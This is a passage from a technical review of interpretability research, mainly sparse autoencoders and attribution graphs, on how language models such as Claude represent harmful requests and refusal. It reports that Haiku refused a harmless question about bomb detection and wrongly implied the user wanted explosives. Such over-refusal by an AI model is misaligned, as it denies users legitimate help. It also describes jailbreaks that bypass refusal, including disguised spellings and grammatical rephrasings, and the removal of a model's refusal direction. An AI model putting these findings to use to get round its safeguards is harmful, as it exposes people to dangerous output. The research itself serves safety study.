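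A dictionary may also work less well on text unlike its training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an ideal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs satisfied these conditions on their training data but failed them increasingly as the test data became more different. A dictionary that seems to work well on web text might therefore decompose a jailbreak attempt poorly.

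### Where Claude's safety features came from

The catalogue of safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet draws on two of the three dictionaries. By a count of the appendix, 68 of its 90 entries come from the 34-million-feature dictionary, 22 from the 1-million-feature one, and none from the one in between:

| Heading in the appendix | 1M | 34M |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | 1 | 13 |
| Software exploits and vulnerabilities | 2 | 1 |
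| Toxicity, hate and abuse | 0 | 6 |
| Power-seeking behavior | 5 | 2 |
| Dangers of artificial intelligence | 0 | 11 |
| Dangerous or criminal behavior | 4 | 7 |
| Weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks | 2 | 12 |
| Deception and social manipulation | 1 | 9 |
| Situational awareness | 5 | 0 |
| Representations of self | 0 | 6 |
| Politics | 2 | 1 |

The steering experiments used features for secrecy, sycophantic praise, unsafe code and internal conflict from the smallest dictionary, and features for scam emails, backdoors and awareness of gender bias from the largest. The treacherous-turn and biological-weapons features also came from the largest.

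The features listed in the table differ by dictionary size, but they may not show what size adds. The smallest dictionary has one listed feature for discussion of biological weapons, while the largest has several narrower ones. The smallest also has a feature for betrayal and friends turning on each other, while the largest has one for people who reveal their true goals after some triggering event. These differences look like feature splitting. Every listed feature about dangerous AI comes from the largest dictionary.

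But the researchers mostly searched with prompts, so the list reflects where they looked. It's hard to explain any other way why the list has no features from the middle dictionary. With 4 million features, that dictionary must have some for violence or fraud.

The dictionaries differ in training as well as size. The group chose the number of training steps for the largest run to suit its computing budget, and used lower learning rates for larger runs. Each size has only one run, so differences between sizes could partly reflect the random starting point. A controlled comparison would pass the same texts through several dictionaries of each size and measure how well the best feature in each separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

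### New features and assembled ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test of dictionary size, though not of safety. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and kept the text, number of tokens and sparsity penalty the same. They wanted to know whether SAEs approach a canonical set of units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

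Their first method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the feature duplicates something already there, and they can instead swap it with the features most similar to it. They counted a feature as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every feature in the smaller dictionary, and as a duplicate otherwise.

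When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features (43% of the larger dictionary) were new. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On text containing the phrase, the smaller dictionary's error rose 0.59 above its usual level, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. Small dictionaries therefore miss some of what the model represents, as in the London boroughs example.

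Many of the remaining features resembled existing ones, and some resembled several at once. The paper explains this with an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one activates at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, even though the model represents colour and shape independently.

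To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

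The parts also closely resembled features from an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 features, so some features in larger dictionaries seem to combine features that smaller dictionaries represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts don't fully account for the larger dictionaries' features. Leask and colleagues studied two small models, and their dictionaries were all much smaller than Claude's largest. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic units, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

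The result makes it harder to claim that a large dictionary has isolated a harm. Claude's largest dictionary has a feature for racist claims about crime. The model may have a separate representation of that idea, or the dictionary may have combined hostility, ethnicity and crime because they often occur together. Either way, the feature would fire on the same passages and look equally clean. A meta-SAE trained on Claude's dictionary might help distinguish these possibilities.

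### Size and the detection of harmful text

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for Gemma 2 models on classifying text for safety. Average scores fell as the dictionaries grew, both with and without taking each feature's highest strength across the text. They fell whether the classifier used feature strengths or only which features were on, but the drop was steepest when it used strengths.

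According to the paper, Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite after first selecting the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. Overfitting might explain the disagreement, since a wider dictionary gives the classifier more inputs to overfit, and selecting a few features first limits this. If so, the decline comes from the classifier. The comparison also uses all the features together, so it does not show what happens to individual harm features as a dictionary grows.

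Tian and colleagues ran their sensitivity test across the public Gemma dictionaries, starting with 2,500 features from each. They did not focus on harm features. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The decline remained after they controlled for how often features fire, so it isn't just because larger dictionaries have many rare features. Absorption would produce a decline like this. A monitor built on one harm feature might therefore miss more cases if its makers switched to a larger dictionary and picked the feature with the most similar label.

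At a given size, dictionaries that allow more features to be active per token had higher sensitivity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that allowing too few also lowers specificity, because the SAE mixes correlated concepts in one feature, as it does when the dictionary is too small. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, simple classifiers that used a few features did best at an intermediate number of active features. Two researchers who train dictionaries of the same size on the same text could therefore disagree about whether a harm feature is mixed because they chose different levels of sparsity.

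### The same recipe with a different starting point

The random starting point also affects which features an SAE learns, even when the size, text and sparsity are fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder patterns and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

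Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 features, 30% were shared. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had good descriptions. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run fires on fragments of words.

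Overlap between SAEs rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries give less stable lists of features. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, the kind used for Claude, overlapped more than top-k SAEs, but none of these studies tested a dictionary of 34 million features. The DeepMind team also told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma collection started from the same random numbers, so finding a feature in two of those dictionaries is weaker evidence than it seems.

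A feature could reappear in one other run by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. Their matching rule was looser, since it compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to match the same one. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

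Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire. Unstable features mostly responded to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. This is weak evidence that harm features that track a subject would be stable, although neither study examined such features separately. But unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones, and a feature for a rare harm would also fire rarely, so it may be unstable.

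The group repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Language models could still write accurate descriptions of many of the resulting features, but hardly any of the features reappeared from run to run. A harm feature can therefore have a convincing description even if the next training run would not produce it. Retraining the SAE a few times takes fairly little compute and would show whether the feature reappears.

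Individual unstable features seldom reappeared across runs, but as a group they occupied similar directions. Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. They reproduced this in an artificial model with 32 dimensions, where 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time. In GPT-2, the region is much less compact, with the unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, so agreement on the region is much weaker than agreement on a feature.

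### Measuring the model without a dictionary

A harm feature that also fires on harmless text may only reflect how one dictionary divided the model's activations. The mixing might disappear with more features, more examples of harmful requests in the training text, or a different level of sparsity. If it persists through all of these changes, it is more likely to come from the model, but it could still come from the SAEs, because they all share some of the same incentives. For example, one of Dorrell's conditions rules out an ideal feature that is active only when another feature is active. A feature for requests about poison that fired only when a general poison feature fired would violate this condition, so finding no such pair reveals little about how the model arranges the two concepts.

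A clean harm feature needs similar scrutiny, because a large dictionary can combine concepts that the model represents separately into one feature. To support claims about the model, researchers need a quantity they can compute from its activations or behaviour without choosing a dictionary size.

The refusal direction is one such quantity, and a small extension of it would address the question of harm as a subject and harm as conduct. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on similar harmless requests, and let $\mathbf{h}$ be the average on neutral passages about harm minus the average on similar passages about other things. Then

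$$\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{h})=\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}\|}$$

is close to 1 if the layer represents harmful requests mainly as mentions of harm, and close to 0 if it distinguishes them in some other way. The answer depends on the layer and on the choice of texts, but not on the size of any dictionary. A linear probe is also independent of dictionary size, though a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

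Neither measure shows whether the model uses the two directions separately. To test this, researchers could remove a harmful ability by any method and measure how much unrelated ability the model loses. The smallest loss that any method could achieve is a property of the model, but each experiment gives only an upper limit on it, because a better method might do less damage. If suppressing a feature for bomb-making also ruins the model's ability in chemistry, the dictionary's direction for that feature may be a poor one. Removing the harmful ability once without damaging the other would show that the two can be separated, but a persuasive case that they can't would require many failures with quite different methods.

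## How a harmful request is recognised: evidence from attribution graphs

A model might recognise a harmful request through one dedicated representation, or by combining representations it also uses for harmless purposes, such as those for a chemical, a hazard and a person asking for help. Reading what features respond to and testing them as detectors can't settle which it does, because neither method shows what made a feature fire or what the feature then caused. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace these causes and effects.

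Templeton and colleagues tried a simpler version on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They estimated how much each active feature contributed to the next word as

$$s_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})$$

where $s_i$ is the feature's strength, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, which measures how quickly the word's score changes as the activation moves in each direction. This is how they found that the broad harm-topic feature contributed most to "cannot" when Claude refused the methamphetamine request. But the dictionary covered only the middle layer. It couldn't show which earlier features had switched this one on, or what the later layers did with it.

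### How researchers build the graph

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the neurons with a component called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE takes in an activation and rebuilds that same activation. A transcoder takes in what the neurons receive and predicts what they produce, also by way of sparse features. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. Leaving out a constant, the predicted output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ is

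$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(\ell)}=\sum_{i\,:\,k_i\le \ell} s_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $k_i$ is the layer at which feature $i$ reads and $\mathbf{d}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the direction it writes in layer $\ell$.

The predicted neuron output is never exact, so the researchers add error nodes, which hold the difference between the real output and the prediction. With these nodes, the substitute model gives the same output as the original on the prompt under study. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much of the computation the features do not capture.

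The researchers also freeze attention, meaning that they record which tokens drew information from which others in the original run and treat that pattern as fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 paper that uses the same method, describes a further freeze on the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps. After this, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, and the input to any feature $t$ becomes an exact sum:

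$$\text{input}_t=\sum_i s_i\,w_{i\to t}+\text{contributions from tokens and errors}+b_t$$

Each product $s_i\,w_{i\to t}$ is the weight of one arrow in the graph, from feature $i$ to feature $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant.

In an example with invented numbers, a harmful-request feature activates when its input exceeds 2. On one prompt it receives 1.5 from a chemical-hazard feature, 1.0 from a chat feature that represents a user addressing an assistant, and 0.2 from an error node. The total is 2.7, so it activates. Without the hazard feature the total would be 1.2, and without the chat feature 1.7. The harmful-request feature therefore needs both, although neither represents a harmful request.

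To build the graph, the researchers start from one word of the model's reply and compute every arrow leading into it. They repeat this for the features that contributed, working back to the prompt. They then remove the features and arrows that made little difference, and sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar meanings.

These findings describe the substitute model. To test whether the original works the same way, researchers fix the labels and groups of features, then change those groups in the original and look at what it writes. Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the technique holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer will match the graph automatically. The model's written output is a better test because nothing forces it to match the graph.

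Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features across all layers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

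### Bleach, ammonia and an advertisement

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia. It refuses to write one for cleaning with both together, because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. No single word in the request is alarming, so the model has to infer the danger.

Haiku's refusals usually start with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I". Features for individual words such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" fed a group of features for the dangers of mixing household cleaning products. That group, together with features that recognise the human-assistant conversation format, fed a group for harmful requests from a human. These fed a group for an assistant refusing, which fed a group that promotes the word "I" at the start of a refusal. The researchers note that the boundaries between the last three groups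 are fuzzy.

The features for the assistant and for refusal partly suppressed another group of features, which represents an assistant warning a user. The team suspects that training pushed Haiku so firmly towards apologising that an apology takes the place of a warning, which might have been a better reply.

They then suppressed three of the groups in turn. The paper calls these ablations, but the researchers set the features to two or three times their original strength with the sign reversed, which is a stronger intervention than setting them to zero.

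| Group suppressed | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant format | An immediate warning in place of the usual refusal |

Suppressing the hazard group also weakened the refusal features and the warning features. The later warning appeared because the researchers suppressed the group only in the prompt, and Haiku's reply mentioned bleach and ammonia again.

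The hazard features are harm-topic features in the sense used so far. They represent the kind of chemical fact printed on a product label, and their strongest effects here depended on which other features were active. In a conversation they led to a refusal, but when the refusal features were inactive they led to safety advice. Removing the hazard features to try to make the model safer would remove both its grounds for refusing and its ability to warn people.

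The evidence for this is three completions of one prompt, but they fit the graph well. The safety notice in particular would be hard to explain if a single harm feature controlled everything.

### From one prompt to many

A graph applies to one prompt only. To look for connections that hold more generally, Lindsey and colleagues used an average over many tokens of text:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_t\,s_i]}{\mathbb{E}[s_t]}\;w_{i\to t}$$

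Here $w_{i\to t}$ is the direct connection through the residual stream, which doesn't depend on the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The fraction is large when feature $i$ tends to be strongly active on the tokens where feature $t$ is active. Without the fraction, a large weight between two features that never fire together would look important. However, the measure leaves out anything that attention carries from one token to another.

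The team started from a general harmful-request feature and followed these weights backwards to features for particular kinds of harm, including assassination, blackmail and criminals. These features weren't specific to conversations. The team also followed the weights forwards and found refusal features deeper in the model.

As a check, the researchers built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and the general weights connected these features strongly to each other. The directions these features write in fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that Haiku uses something more complicated than a single yes-or-no test for harm. Since every prompt was harmful, the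 ranking doesn't show how often the same features fire on innocent requests.

The team's account has two layers:

- Harm-topic features, such as one for backdoors in hacking, fire mostly on the kind of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a great deal of general text.
- Harmful-request features respond to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in conversations, and receive input from the harm-topic features.

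The researchers found very few refusal features in dictionaries they trained only on pretraining text. They take this as a hint that the model learns about many kinds of harm separately during pretraining, and that fine-tuning, the later training on example conversations, then connects these to a new, general idea of a harmful request.

Even the second layer responds to more than its name suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, tested one of Haiku's harmful-request features on short prompts and measured its strength as a percentage of the strongest example in the published display. A direct question about how to make a bomb reached 79%, and a question about making a chemical weapon reached 68%. A question about what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a notorious manual of explosives and drugs, reached 78%, and a bare command to search for a copy of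 the book reached 89%. The feature is still much closer to "harmful request" than to "harm", but a historian's question about the book would also activate it.

The same notes describe a feature whose public examples make it look specific to bomb-making. But it fired just as strongly on a username containing the word "bomb", a question about slang and an emoji. The public examples came from a narrow collection of text that lacked such cases.

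### Why the subject alone is not enough

The two-layer account implies that a dangerous subject alone should not trigger a refusal. Haiku can discuss bombs with someone who wants to know how police detect them. Lindsey and colleagues were able to test this with a jailbreak in which the user disguised the word "bomb". Haiku worked out the word and wrote it at the start of its reply without refusing.

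At that point, features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, but the two most plausible harmful-request features had reached only about 30% and 10% of their strength on an undisguised request. The researchers' explanation is that the model had not yet connected the request for instructions to the subject of bombs.

They tested this by changing the strength of features at the word "bomb" in Haiku's reply. Turning up a feature for *making* a bomb, to ten times the strength it reaches later in the same reply, activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Turning up features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts had much less effect, and the chance of an immediate refusal stayed at or below 6% across the range of strengths tested.

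A companion experiment in Anthropic's notes complicates this. The researchers disguised the word in a different way and expected Haiku's behaviour to fall between its responses to the jailbreak and to the plain request. Instead, Haiku refused more often than it did with the plain request, even though the graph contained no features for making a bomb. The general bomb features fed the harmful-request features directly, a connection that had failed to cause a refusal before.

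Because the word "make" had little weight in the graph, the team asked how to *detect* a bomb, using the same disguised spelling. Haiku refused this harmless question too, although it answered the same question in ordinary spelling. One of the bomb features was more active on the version Haiku answered, so this feature can't explain the refusal. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the odd spelling resembles jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature that would confirm this.

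In refusing the harmless question about bomb detection, Haiku also wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. A graph for the word "creating" suggests that it came from the subject of bombs combined with the refusal already under way, which favoured naming something harmful. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, Haiku instead wrote "bomb detection", which accurately described the question. A refusal that names an offence is therefore poor evidence that the model recognised that offence in the request.

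### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published cases from these successes. This matters particularly for the two-layer account, because the method can easily trace a refusal that a model assembles from a few recognisable concepts, whereas one that depends on hundreds of faint influences would look like noise or error nodes. If both kinds exist, the published cases would overrepresent the first.

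The graph's largest omission is attention. The graph can show that information about bleach and ammonia reached the end of the prompt, but not why attention carried it there, because the researchers take the attention patterns as given. In the bomb experiment, turning up the "make a bomb" feature produced a refusal only when the researchers let the change alter attention. The graph therefore leaves out part of the mechanism that turned a harmful-request signal into a refusal. In a related experiment published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, researchers gave 129 multiple-choice questions to Haiku, each with a statement of harmful intent. They found a feature for refusing and redirecting that acted on attention.

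The graphs also include only features that fired. They can show what caused a refusal, but they are much less useful for explaining why a harmful-request feature did not fire, which is what someone investigating a jailbreak most wants to know.

The researchers used their own judgement to sort many individual features into the hazard, harmful-request and refusal groups, and another team might have sorted them differently. The neat chain of three stages could partly reflect this sorting. But the sorting doesn't determine what Haiku writes when they suppress a group, so the interventions offer some protection against this problem.

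Two projects try to reduce the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, with about 2.5 million features. For each graph, a language model writes four or five variations of the original prompt that keep its sentence structure but change its content, to help show what each feature tracks. *ADAG* (2026) sorts and describes the parts of a graph automatically, and applies this to questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier manual work had found much the same two steps in that model as in Haiku, which is encouraging for the method, although a capital city is a much better-defined answer than "harmful".

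Lindsey and colleagues think the method could catch a safety problem by luck but has a very significant chance of missing one, so finding none should give very little reassurance.

### Harm and refusal in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments, since the model's weights are private. But researchers have found several parts of the same pattern in models with public weights, mostly using other methods.

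Ordinary concepts can push a model towards refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on three harmless prompts that sound slightly suspicious. They asked about a strategy for hugging someone, a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to transfer payment for a service. The model answered all three, but for each prompt the researchers found features that could make it refuse. One of those for the laboratory prompt was labelled "infectious disease". A medical textbook would also activate such a feature, so here a feature with a harmless everyday use contributed to a refusal.

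The two layers also appear to be distinct outside Claude. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) reports that two open chat models have separate sets of features for harm and refusal, and that the harm features influence the refusal features. This result is the closest match to the Haiku account, and because it was found with SAEs, it doesn't depend on cross-layer transcoders.

In Haiku, harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks between the user's message and the start of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) followed seven refusal-related transcoder features, one in each layer from 18 to 24, in a chat version of Gemma 2. They were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful text. When the researchers inserted the markers that normally end the user's turn and begin the model's, the features became strongly active and the model switched to refusing. The features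 therefore don't seem to track harmful content alone, though the demonstration used a single prompt.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three requests, about hacking, pornography and car theft. The word naming the harmful act had the main effect in the early and middle layers, and the tendency to refuse then built up on the tokens after it. This matches the order in the Haiku graphs, but the method identifies only which tokens and layers matter and does not show which concepts they carry.

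Refusal may depend on a fairly small part of the model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) ranked about 261,000 connections inside a model by their effect on refusal. The model normally refused 94% of 64 harmful prompts, and removing its refusal direction cut this to 6%. With that direction removed, keeping normal values on only the top 3,000 connections, about 1% of the total, restored refusals to 95%. Disabling those 3,000 in the intact model cut refusals to 20%, while disabling random sets of the same size barely changed its tendency to refuse. These results don't show what the connections represent, so a small refusal circuit could still draw on concepts the model uses everywhere.

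The Haiku study examined what happens before the first word of a reply, but current models often write pages of reasoning before they reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examined four such open models. Fixing the written reasoning removed much of the variation in whether a model refused. In models trained to imitate a larger model's output, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could entirely determine whether the model refused. For a reasoning model, a graph drawn from the first word of the final answer would start too late, because the decision to refuse may depend on a sentence the model wrote hundreds of words earlier.

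### What fine-tuning connects

The most ambitious claim in the Haiku account is that pretraining supplies the concepts of harm and fine-tuning combines them into a general recognition of harmful requests. The main direct evidence is the shortage of refusal features in dictionaries trained on pretraining text, but this shortage has another explanation. A dictionary mostly learns features for things common in its own training text, as Kissane and colleagues' Qwen dictionaries showed for refusal. Pretraining text contains few requests to an assistant, so a dictionary trained on it could lack refusal features even if the model already had them.

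Base models, which have not been fine-tuned, offer a fairer test, and *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that they do refuse some harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, the refusal direction found in the chat model could also cause and prevent refusals in the base model. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't create refusal from nothing. It could still form most of the connections between refusal and a wide range of harms, a weaker claim that fits both sets of results.

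If fine-tuning makes the connections, it should also connect refusal to features that merely happened to be common in the training conversations. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found an example in grammar. They rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. All 16 open models they tested were more likely to comply with at least one of these forms than with the command. For the form that worked best against each model, the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts rose by 15 to 71 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably safer.

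The models still recognised the harm. A simple classifier trained on the activations for commands separated harmful requests from similar-sounding harmless ones about equally well in every grammatical form. Its accuracy was only around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the result is stronger evidence that recognition was consistent across forms than that it was accurate.

To find out what did change, the researchers looked for features in the first five layers of Gemma 2 2B that would push the model towards refusal. They scored each feature by taking the product of its direction and a gradient, much like the 2024 estimate for "cannot", but used the gradient of the overall tendency to refuse. They kept features that differed between commands and another grammatical form, and picked by hand those with labels about grammar or phrasing. One was labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions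 related to actions or commands", which is unrelated to harm.

Turning this feature up made the model refuse every harmful request that it had answered when the request was not phrased as a command. Turning up three random features to the same strength switched 18% of the harmful requests to refusals. Harmless requests on similar subjects switched to refusals only 49–66% of the time when this feature was turned up, and a separate test on everyday requests found no sign that phrasing a request as a command caused refusals. Turning the feature down on commands produced harmful answers in 8% of cases, so the signal from the harm itself was usually enough to keep the model refusing.

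Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a soft version of an AND-gate, a circuit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on. It resembles the invented sum at the start of this section, with a grammatical feature as one of the contributions. Because they were looking for grammatical features, their experiment shows that grammar contributes to refusal, but not how much it contributes compared with everything else. They found similar features for instructions in Qwen and Llama models.

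The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning examples are heavily skewed towards commands. Three public fine-tuning datasets had this imbalance. Training on more grammatically varied examples cut the success rate of harmful requests in the grammatical form the model handled worst from 85% to 8%, without harming its general abilities.

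## Steering bias features and suppressing hazardous knowledge: the side effects

When Klerings and colleagues amplified a grammar feature to restore refusals, the model also began refusing many harmless requests on similar subjects. Such side effects help show how separate a safety concept is from the rest of a model. If a feature carried only one safety concept, and the model used it for nothing else, changing it should leave other behaviour unchanged. If other behaviour does change, the model may be using the same direction for several purposes, or the researchers may have changed the feature strongly enough to disturb the whole computation.

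Most of the evidence comes from steering social bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet and from suppressing biology and hacking features in small open models to stop the models from answering questions about weapons and cyberattacks.

### Steering 29 features in Claude

The 2024 clamping demonstrations used a few chosen prompts, so they couldn't show what else clamping had changed. Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), covers 29 features from the 34-million-feature dictionary. Most concern gender, age, race, disability or politics, but one concerns Asian food. The team added a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations across the whole prompt, at nine strengths from −20 to 20.

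They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

At steering strengths between −5 and 5, Claude's general ability held up fairly well for all 29 features, but outside that range it fell steeply. In an example from *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024), the gender bias awareness feature was set to a strength of 12, and Claude rambled about men going into elementary school teaching instead of completing the sentence about the nurse. Some of the earlier demonstrations used the same steering method at 10 or 20 times a feature's maximum, so Claude had probably lost a good deal of general ability in those.

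The team hadn't expected every feature to have the same safe range. If the damage depended on a feature's meaning, a feature for Asian food and one for racism would probably have different limits. A shared limit suggests that the damage depends instead on how strongly the feature is steered.

Within the safe range, some features changed answers that had no obvious connection with their labels:

| Feature turned up | What the team measured | Change |
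|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender identity bias | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | Up 13% |
| Pro-life stance | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50% |
| Pro-life stance | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | Up 3.9% |
| Multiple perspectives | Age bias | Down 17% |
| Multiple perspectives | Disability bias | Down 7% |

The changes for the multiple perspectives feature are between steering strengths of 0 and 5, and the other changes are between −5 and 5. The gender feature raised gender bias despite its label, perhaps because the label describes a subject and not an attitude toward it. The label also gives no reason to expect an effect on age bias, and the team points out that the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age.

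The effect of the pro-life feature on immigration answers is easier to explain, because Durmus and colleagues got a similar effect by prompting alone. They told Claude to hold a particular view on abortion, then asked it about immigration. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to support abortion rights in general, and 51% of the time when told to oppose abortion in general. The pattern wasn't smooth, since a prompt for *strong* support of abortion rights produced 41%, but the results still suggest that the connection was already in the model. Claude presumably learned from human writing that these opinions often go together. The team didn't run this comparison for gender and age.

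A feature with broad effects can also be useful. Turning up either the multiple-perspectives feature or a neutrality feature tended to lower bias scores on all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on the benchmark, but the multiple-perspectives feature didn't.

The study's 29 features are a tiny fraction of 34 million, and the team estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples per question, so small effects are unreliable. They also steered Claude while it was reading the question, so some of the changes could come from Claude misunderstanding it.

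Later work on bias disagrees about side effects. Patil, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Neurosurgeon*, claim to reduce bias in targeted areas of Gemma 2 9B without altering its core functionality. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares models before and after fine-tuning. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. An overall bias score can hide this difference, which matters because people nearly always use fine-tuned models.

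### Removing knowledge about biological weapons

Unlearning means making a trained model lose particular knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to do this with features in the chat versions of Gemma 2B and its successor, Gemma 2 2B. They tested the models on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark meant to stand in for knowledge useful to someone building weapons.

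A model can get a quarter of these four-option questions right by guessing, so the researchers kept only the ones it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. This left 172 questions for the older model. Whenever a chosen feature fired, they clamped it to a negative strength.

The main example is a feature in the older model that fires on evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One test question was why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The model normally gave the right answer more than 99% probability, and setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. Setting it to around −20 made the model more than 99% sure of a particular wrong answer.

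This feature's strongest activation on the WMDP text was 10.88. At that activation, zeroing the feature removes 10.88 units of its direction, while setting it to −20 removes 30.88. The encoder never produces negative activations, so setting the feature to −20 puts the model in a state that ordinary text wouldn't produce through that feature.

The change worked for 19 of the 24 answer orderings of the bat question, and the model's scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall until the setting went beyond −30. A model that had lost the knowledge should guess and get about 6 of the 24 right, but this one seemed to have switched from one confident answer to another.

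To remove more knowledge, the researchers needed more features. They measured how often each feature fired on text related to biological weapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that fired too often on Wikipedia, for example on more than 1% of tokens, and from the rest kept those that fired most often on the weapons text. Most of Wikipedia isn't about biology, so a feature for ordinary virology could pass this filter as easily as one for weaponising a virus.

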